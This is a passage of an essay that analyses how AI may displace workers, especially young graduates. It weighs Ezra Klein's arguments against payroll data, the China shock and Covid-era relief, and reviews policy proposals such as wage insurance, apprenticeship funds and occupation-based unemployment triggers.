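None of these totals can isolate the effect of AI. The best evidence comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover millions of workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. With data through June 2026, it found no evidence of widespread displacement of workers. But employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. In the November 2025 version of the study, the gap for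 young workers was 16 percent.

Slok has a different explanation. According to Fortune (2026), he blames a "low-hire, low-fire" job market, in which companies keep the workers they have and hire few new ones, so young people have trouble getting in. There is a precedent for his caution. After the 2008 recession, many people blamed automation for the slow recovery in jobs. Yglesias (2025), in *It's time to take AI job loss seriously*, recalls arguing at the time that the real cause was weak demand. The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job, which had fallen below 75 percent, was back above 80 percent by 2020. (Yglesias, as his title suggests, is now more worried.)

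But a general hiring slowdown should hurt young people in most occupations, and the Stanford study compares young people in occupations more exposed to AI with those in less exposed ones. Klein suspected that the layoffs came from the end of a hiring binge in technology, which could also explain part of this difference, though it explains less each year the gap keeps widening. AI is probably responsible for a good part of the gap by now, but the payroll records can't prove it.

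The effect on exposed occupations as a whole is much smaller. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that their employment grew by 0.1 percent in the year to July 2026, compared with 1.1 percent in the least exposed occupations. Companies seem to be keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners, which matches Furman's view that AI threatens the junior economist but not the chair.

These figures fit Klein's forecast of some job losses but no collapse better than Amodei's warning that half of all entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear. But Amodei's deadline is still years away, and most of the data come from a period when companies were only starting to use agents.

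### The case for larger losses

The strongest reason to expect worse is that the earlier technologies in Klein's examples each changed a limited range of work and left people related work to move into. A bookkeeper in 1985, for example, could learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei, whose argument Tawil summarizes, thinks AI is different because it has improved within a few years instead of decades, threatens junior workers in many fields at once and is quickly overcoming its weaknesses. If AI can also learn the new tasks it creates, higher demand for the product no longer means higher demand for workers. The economist Anton Korinek has written that if the pursuit of AGI succeeds, labor might become "optional for the economy."

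Some of the people who made the most alarming predictions have softened them. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about work, reported in mid-2026 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse. Amodei was now saying that AI would replace large parts of existing jobs rather than whole jobs. This isn't strong evidence for Klein, because his earlier warning that AI leaders may not understand labor markets applies to their reassuring predictions too.

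Klein accepts that AI might replace workers, even though earlier tools complemented them, because it is flexible and conversational. In his example, the AI sent him to his doctor and therapist. A more capable AI might deal with the allergies itself, and some people already prefer to confide in a machine.

The same possibility threatens the relational sector, which is supposed to absorb displaced workers. Klein worries that AI could offer young people an imitation of friendship and leave them worse at real friendship, just as relational skills become more valuable. His concern is mainly that fewer people will be able to do relational work. Demand for that work could also fall if customers who grow up talking to AI are content to have it teach or counsel them.

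Early figures for home health aides, a relational occupation, are encouraging. In October 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* showed their employment growing fastest among 22-to-25-year-olds. But the aides' work is also physical, so the growth doesn't show that customers would turn down a machine for work that is mostly talking.

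## What government should do for people who lose their jobs

Klein thinks the people who expect AI to transform work have put far too little thought into what government should do about it. He pressed Ben Buchanan, the former Biden adviser, on this in March 2025, in an exchange that Marcus quoted. Buchanan replied that it was consistent to look at the trend and expect the technology soon "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He added that he could see big decisions coming but didn't know for certain what the answers would be.

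Marcus lists two policies from that conversation, export controls on chips and investment in infrastructure. Klein made the complaint about jobs most directly to Jack Clark of Anthropic, in February 2026. He said on The Ezra Klein Show that people had been holding conferences on AI and jobs since long before ChatGPT, but he saw almost nothing the government could use if entry-level jobs became scarce in many industries at once. He said the economy couldn't quickly turn marketing graduates into nurses or data center builders. "Do we have policy?" he asked. Clark said there was "generalized anxiety" but no clear policy ideas.

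Buchanan's answer is a reasonable defense of not having every detail, but a weaker one of having nothing ready. A government can insure people against job loss without knowing when or why it will happen.

### Getting the government itself ready

Also in March 2025, Klein and Tyler Cowen discussed AGI and the government's own staff on Conversations with Tyler. Cowen wanted to cut that staff early on. He pointed out that Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, had eight employees at the peak of its innovation. He thought much of the government could keep the same people at the top and have far fewer below them. Because rules had accumulated for fifty years, he was convinced that only disruption would work, and he thought later administrations could rehire anyone who turned out to be needed.

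Klein wanted to see AI doing the work before anyone was fired because of it. He expected AI's output to create bottlenecks in government, such as in drug testing, so some agencies would need more people. He knew of staff at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau who had been getting money back for scam victims. The Trump administration was pushing such people out just as AI was about to make scams easier.

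But Klein agreed with Cowen that the civil service rules are "archaic" and make it much too hard to hire, fire and reorganize. This matters for displaced workers because the government has to run the programs that help them. Klein had often heard that social insurance programs couldn't get access to Treasury data. When Elon Musk's cost-cutting team got access, Klein concluded that the barrier had never been as firm as people claimed. A benefit based on what someone earned before and after a layoff would need such data.

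### Why 8 million might be harder than 80 million

In his May 2026 column, Klein argued that the country might find it harder to handle AI displacing 8 million workers than 80 million. "We are crueler when the displacement is more limited," he wrote. He thought losing 80 million jobs would force the government to restructure the economy. After a smaller loss, he expects politicians to suggest the workers are to blame, offer them a few months of unemployment insurance or retraining that doesn't work, and then mostly forget them.

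He had tried the idea on Clark in February, reasoning that "when things are emergencies, we respond."

Taken literally, this is a claim about total hardship, and it is hard to believe. Even if the government did nothing for the 8 million, it would have to replace more than 90 percent of the 80 million's losses for them to suffer less in total than the 8 million. The claim is much more plausible if it is about how the government would treat each person who lost a job.

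Much also depends on how quickly AI displaces workers. The United States lost roughly 8 million jobs in the Great Recession, and Congress responded, though *Abundance* (Klein and Thompson, 2025) calls the 2009 stimulus too small and the recovery "achingly slow." If AI displaced 8 million people over five years, that would be 1.6 million a year. Americans lose about 30 million jobs to layoffs and business closures in an ordinary year, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *AI versus the China Shock*. An extra 5 percent would be easy to miss in the national figures, and Klein's warning best fits this slower displacement.

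### The China shock

Klein's main precedent is the China shock, the loss of American jobs to Chinese imports in the 1990s and 2000s. He puts the loss at around 2 million jobs, which is at the top of the 1 to 2 million range from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. The loss was small for an economy where employers hire about 5 million people every month, but it devastated particular towns, and he writes that the country did "very, very little" to help them.

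The group's researchers doubt that AI will do the same kind of damage, because it threatens different people. They looked at the 5 percent of workers most exposed to Chinese imports, about 6 million people, all in manufacturing. Most had no education beyond high school. The studies they draw on found that low-wage workers in the hardest-hit industries lost 1.2 years' pay over the next 16 years, compared with similar workers elsewhere. The best-paid third lost essentially nothing and tended to leave early for other firms and industries, while low-wage workers more often stayed until the mass layoffs.

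The workers most exposed to AI look more like those who escaped the harm from Chinese imports. The researchers counted a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes. About a quarter of workers have at least half their tasks exposed, and most of them have a bachelor's degree. They are also more spread out geographically. The ten local labor markets most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, while the ten most exposed to AI have 1.2 times the average. On The New Bazaar's *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026), Adam Ozimek, one of the researchers, noted that Raleigh and San Jose were among the places most exposed to Chinese imports and did fine, which he credits to their educated workforces.

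This is good evidence against assuming that a displaced marketer will suffer as a displaced furniture worker did. Klein's truckers, who mostly lack degrees, have more to fear. But educated workers got through the China shock partly by moving to industries that imports didn't touch, and AI could reach many of those industries at the same time. The researchers also mention in a footnote that the China shock was especially hard on people who were new to their jobs. That describes young graduates, whose jobs AI seems to be affecting most so far.

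Not everyone in an educated city has a degree. Digital Planet's *The China shock hollowed out factory towns* reports a professor's view that white-collar cities will be hit next, including the "urban coffee shop." A laid-off consultant may well find another job, but a barista who loses work when customers like her stop coming has less to fall back on.

Recovery would be easier if job losses were spread widely, since no town would lose most of its employers at once. But political neglect could get worse, because a member of Congress can point to a closed factory, while 300 graduates who each failed to find a first job in a different city are easy to overlook, or to blame.

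### What Covid showed

Klein gives Covid as an example of a shock big enough to force action. He writes that government income support made lockdown a time of "unexpected prosperity for millions of workers." Klein and Thompson cite the $2.2 trillion CARES Act and the $1.9 trillion American Rescue Plan, and say that Democrats deliberately risked inflation to avoid mass joblessness.

They avoided the joblessness, but inflation "returned with a vengeance," as Klein and Thompson put it. Demand was too high, and the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had damaged supply chains. The May column leaves out the inflation, though it may matter less for AI. In the pandemic, the government was handing out money while people were producing less. If AI displaced workers because it could do their jobs, output would hold up or grow, and there would be more for people to buy with their checks.

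A bigger difference is that people expected the pandemic to end. The extra $600 a week that the CARES Act added to unemployment benefits lasted about four months. Governments had also closed many workplaces, so it would have been strange to blame workers for losing their jobs, even if only a few had. Covid therefore shows that Washington can replace lost wages quickly, but not that voters would support doing so for years for people whose old jobs are never coming back.

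### What Clark offered, and why Klein found it depressing

When Klein pressed him for policies, Clark suggested apprenticeships and longer unemployment benefits, especially for the occupations hit hardest. If job losses got worse, he would add much larger social programs or subsidize jobs where people were needed. He thought the government could afford the biggest of these measures only if AI brought very rapid growth.

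"I always find this answer depressing," Klein said. He said people on unemployment benefits want to get off them because they want the dignity and company of a job as well as the money. He also said retraining had a poor record with manufacturing workers and the country had not been "putting in the reps" to get better at it. He cited no studies for this, then or in the May column.

Clark replied that the most useful thing a government can give displaced workers is time. People who have to take the first available job often end up with lower pay and stay there. A few more months would let them look for a job that uses their skills. He said economic research supports this well.

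Klein agreed that time was the right way to think about it, but noted that buying people time usually means helping them wait out a disruption. AI improves faster than people can retrain, and people adjust faster than governments do. Someone might spend a year preparing to build data centers, then find that the country no longer needs as many. A longer search could then leave a worker in a worse market than before.

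This is Klein's best objection to Clark's list, but it is strongest if AI keeps spreading into new occupations faster than displaced workers can move. If companies adopt it more slowly, as Clark expects outside Silicon Valley, a few extra months would still help a great deal. In the faster case, Clark said, the economy would be "running extremely hot," so the country could afford huge projects that created new kinds of work. But Congress would still have to approve those projects, and Klein had just said that governments move more slowly than anyone else involved.

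Clark also hoped that better data would make politicians act. Anthropic publishes a state-by-state index of how people use its AI, so that Clark can show an official from Indiana how AI use there relates to the state's main employers. Such data could make scattered job losses easier to see. But Anthropic is measuring the effects of its own product, so governments should collect some data of their own.

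### What Klein proposes himself

In December 2025 the host of The Last Invention asked Klein for his own policy agenda, and Klein answered that there was "too much uncertainty for policy to be a full answer yet." Buchanan had told him something similar nine months earlier. Klein's priorities included better ways to test AI systems and find out what is happening inside the labs, and tough rules on the AI companions children can use, with age verification. He expected AI to make the labor market less human before it caused mass unemployment, as software began to interview applicants and monitor staff.

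Klein named measures that a legislature could pass for children, but for workers he described the problem without naming any. He told the host that Democrats thinking of running for president in 2028 also expected upheaval in the labor market but weren't sure they had a good policy for it.

Klein argued for working on nearer problems first, comparing AI policy to weight training, in which nobody starts by trying for a world record. He argued that a government that can't protect seven-year-olds from unregulated chatbots won't manage anything harder. He thought a universal basic income might make sense if AI one day produces enormous wealth, but "we're not there now," and it was too early to plan for the end of wage labor.

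Klein came closest to a proposal with Clark, when he asked what society wants AI to do and imagined the government naming 15 problems and offering $10 billion or $15 billion in prizes for solving them. Clark doubted that this would change Anthropic's priorities, because companies lack a clear path for getting a solution into use in the public sector. Klein worried that if AI companies mainly compete to help employers cut junior staff, the public will have good reason to distrust the technology. Prizes might give people something to like about AI, but they wouldn't provide income to people who lose their jobs.

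*Abundance* opens with a scene set in 2050, in which most people finish what used to be a week's work in a few days and earn as much as before. Klein and Thompson credit this to AI along with "labor rights, and economic reforms." They write that AI's profits are shared because it draws on the collective knowledge of humanity, but here too they don't say whether that happens through taxes, public ownership or something else.

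A three-day week requires less technological progress than it seems to. People would have to produce 67 percent more per hour to do five days' work in three. At 2.1 percent a year, the latest figure for American productivity growth, that would take about 25 years. But workers would have to take the whole gain as time off, with no rise in their weekly pay, and employers would have to let them. So Klein can doubt that AI will bring a productivity boom and still consistently hope for a three-day week. He has said the least about the hard part, which is getting the gains to workers.

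### Wage insurance, apprenticeships and other plans

Others have been more specific. Molly Kinder studied AI and work for three years at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and left in June 2026 to start an organization devoted to solutions. In Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, she predicts a "messy middle" that could last for decades, with most jobs surviving but losses falling heavily on well-paid office work. Her forecast is very close to Klein's.

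She considers wage insurance essential for older workers. It pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a new one at lower pay. One of her examples is a former USAID official who earned about $200,000 and whose best option was a teaching job that paid 60 percent less. If a program covered half the difference, for example, it would add $60,000 a year to the official's new salary of about $80,000, which would be a good reason to take the job instead of holding out for one like the last.

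But the teacher in the next classroom, who has never earned $200,000, would get $80,000 for the same work. Kinder herself makes a similar objection to a universal basic income large enough to replace an engineer's salary, asking why anyone would keep policing streets or staffing hospitals for less. Wage insurance at least requires people to work. A cap on payments would reduce the unfairness but cover less of the former official's loss.

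Wage insurance and unemployment benefits would do little for young people who can't get started, because both depend on having had a job to lose. Kinder proposes a workforce reinvestment fund for them. Industries that cut young workers would pay into it and could get the money back only by offering white-collar apprenticeships. Despite his doubts about such programs, Klein gave Clark a good argument for something like this. He said that when he hired young journalists, he was partly investing in what they would become. If AI can do a beginner's work today, a company has less reason to make that investment, especially if the trained employee may leave for a competitor.

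The policy would be hard to design. An industry might cut young workers because of a recession, and would then have to pay when it was already struggling. Companies could also relabel junior jobs they would have offered anyway. Kinder says the idea polls extremely well, though that doesn't show it would work. She plans to experiment with policies of this kind.

If the market produces too few good jobs, Kinder would have the government create some, perhaps addressing social problems. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Democratic presidents, also puts jobs first. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) argues that full employment should be the goal, and criticizes both basic income and newer plans for an "AI dividend" paid equally to everyone. That fits Klein's remark that people want dignity and company from work. Matt Bruenig, who writes about the welfare state, sees less need for anything new. In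 *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, Bruenig (2026) argues that the solutions to insecurity "have already been figured out" and that productive technology makes them easier to carry out. His editor added that the country may not use them, which is Klein's point too.

Ozimek told The New Bazaar that the safety net should help people who lose their jobs whether the cause is a robot, an import or a change in taste. The practical case for ignoring the cause is strong. If Klein is right to suspect that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, a benefit reserved for people who lost their jobs to AI would lead to arguments about who qualified. Ozimek also favors wage subsidies for low earners and thinks skilled workers need less help.

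By late 2026, Klein's complaint that there was almost no usable policy had become harder to defend. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts the options into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts," and economist Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* gives costs for a form of "transition insurance." Klein had also told Clark that the country has plenty of good policies in general, and that the trouble is getting them through the political system.

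### The case for waiting

Unemployment is low, and nobody knows which occupations AI will hit hardest. A program designed now could train people for the wrong jobs or subsidize companies that were never going to lay anyone off. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* recommends targeted, adaptable policies over a sweeping intervention because the effects will be uneven. Marcus warned in 2025 that policymakers were neglecting the possibility that AGI was still far off. The Economic Innovation Group's researchers add that if AI did cause very large job losses, the Federal Reserve could do more to offset them than it could to offset losses in a few factory towns, and the economy would probably be growing fast.

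Clark thought problems like these become easier to act on once they are obviously a crisis. But if Klein is right about the 8 million, an obvious crisis may never come. Kinder thinks the country is very bad at helping people after they lose their jobs, and Ozimek says that by the time governments talk about compensating the losers, it is too late. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence*, from November 2026, rejects uncertainty as an excuse for failing to help workers now.

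There is a strong case for waiting to introduce a basic income or large public job programs, which would cost a great deal even if the job losses never came. The case for waiting is much weaker for insurance, because it pays out mainly when people lose their jobs. The United States already extends unemployment benefits automatically in bad times, but the trigger is a state's overall unemployment rate, which would barely move if the rate among marketers tripled. Congress could add a trigger for individual occupations now, without deciding whether AI caused the job losses.
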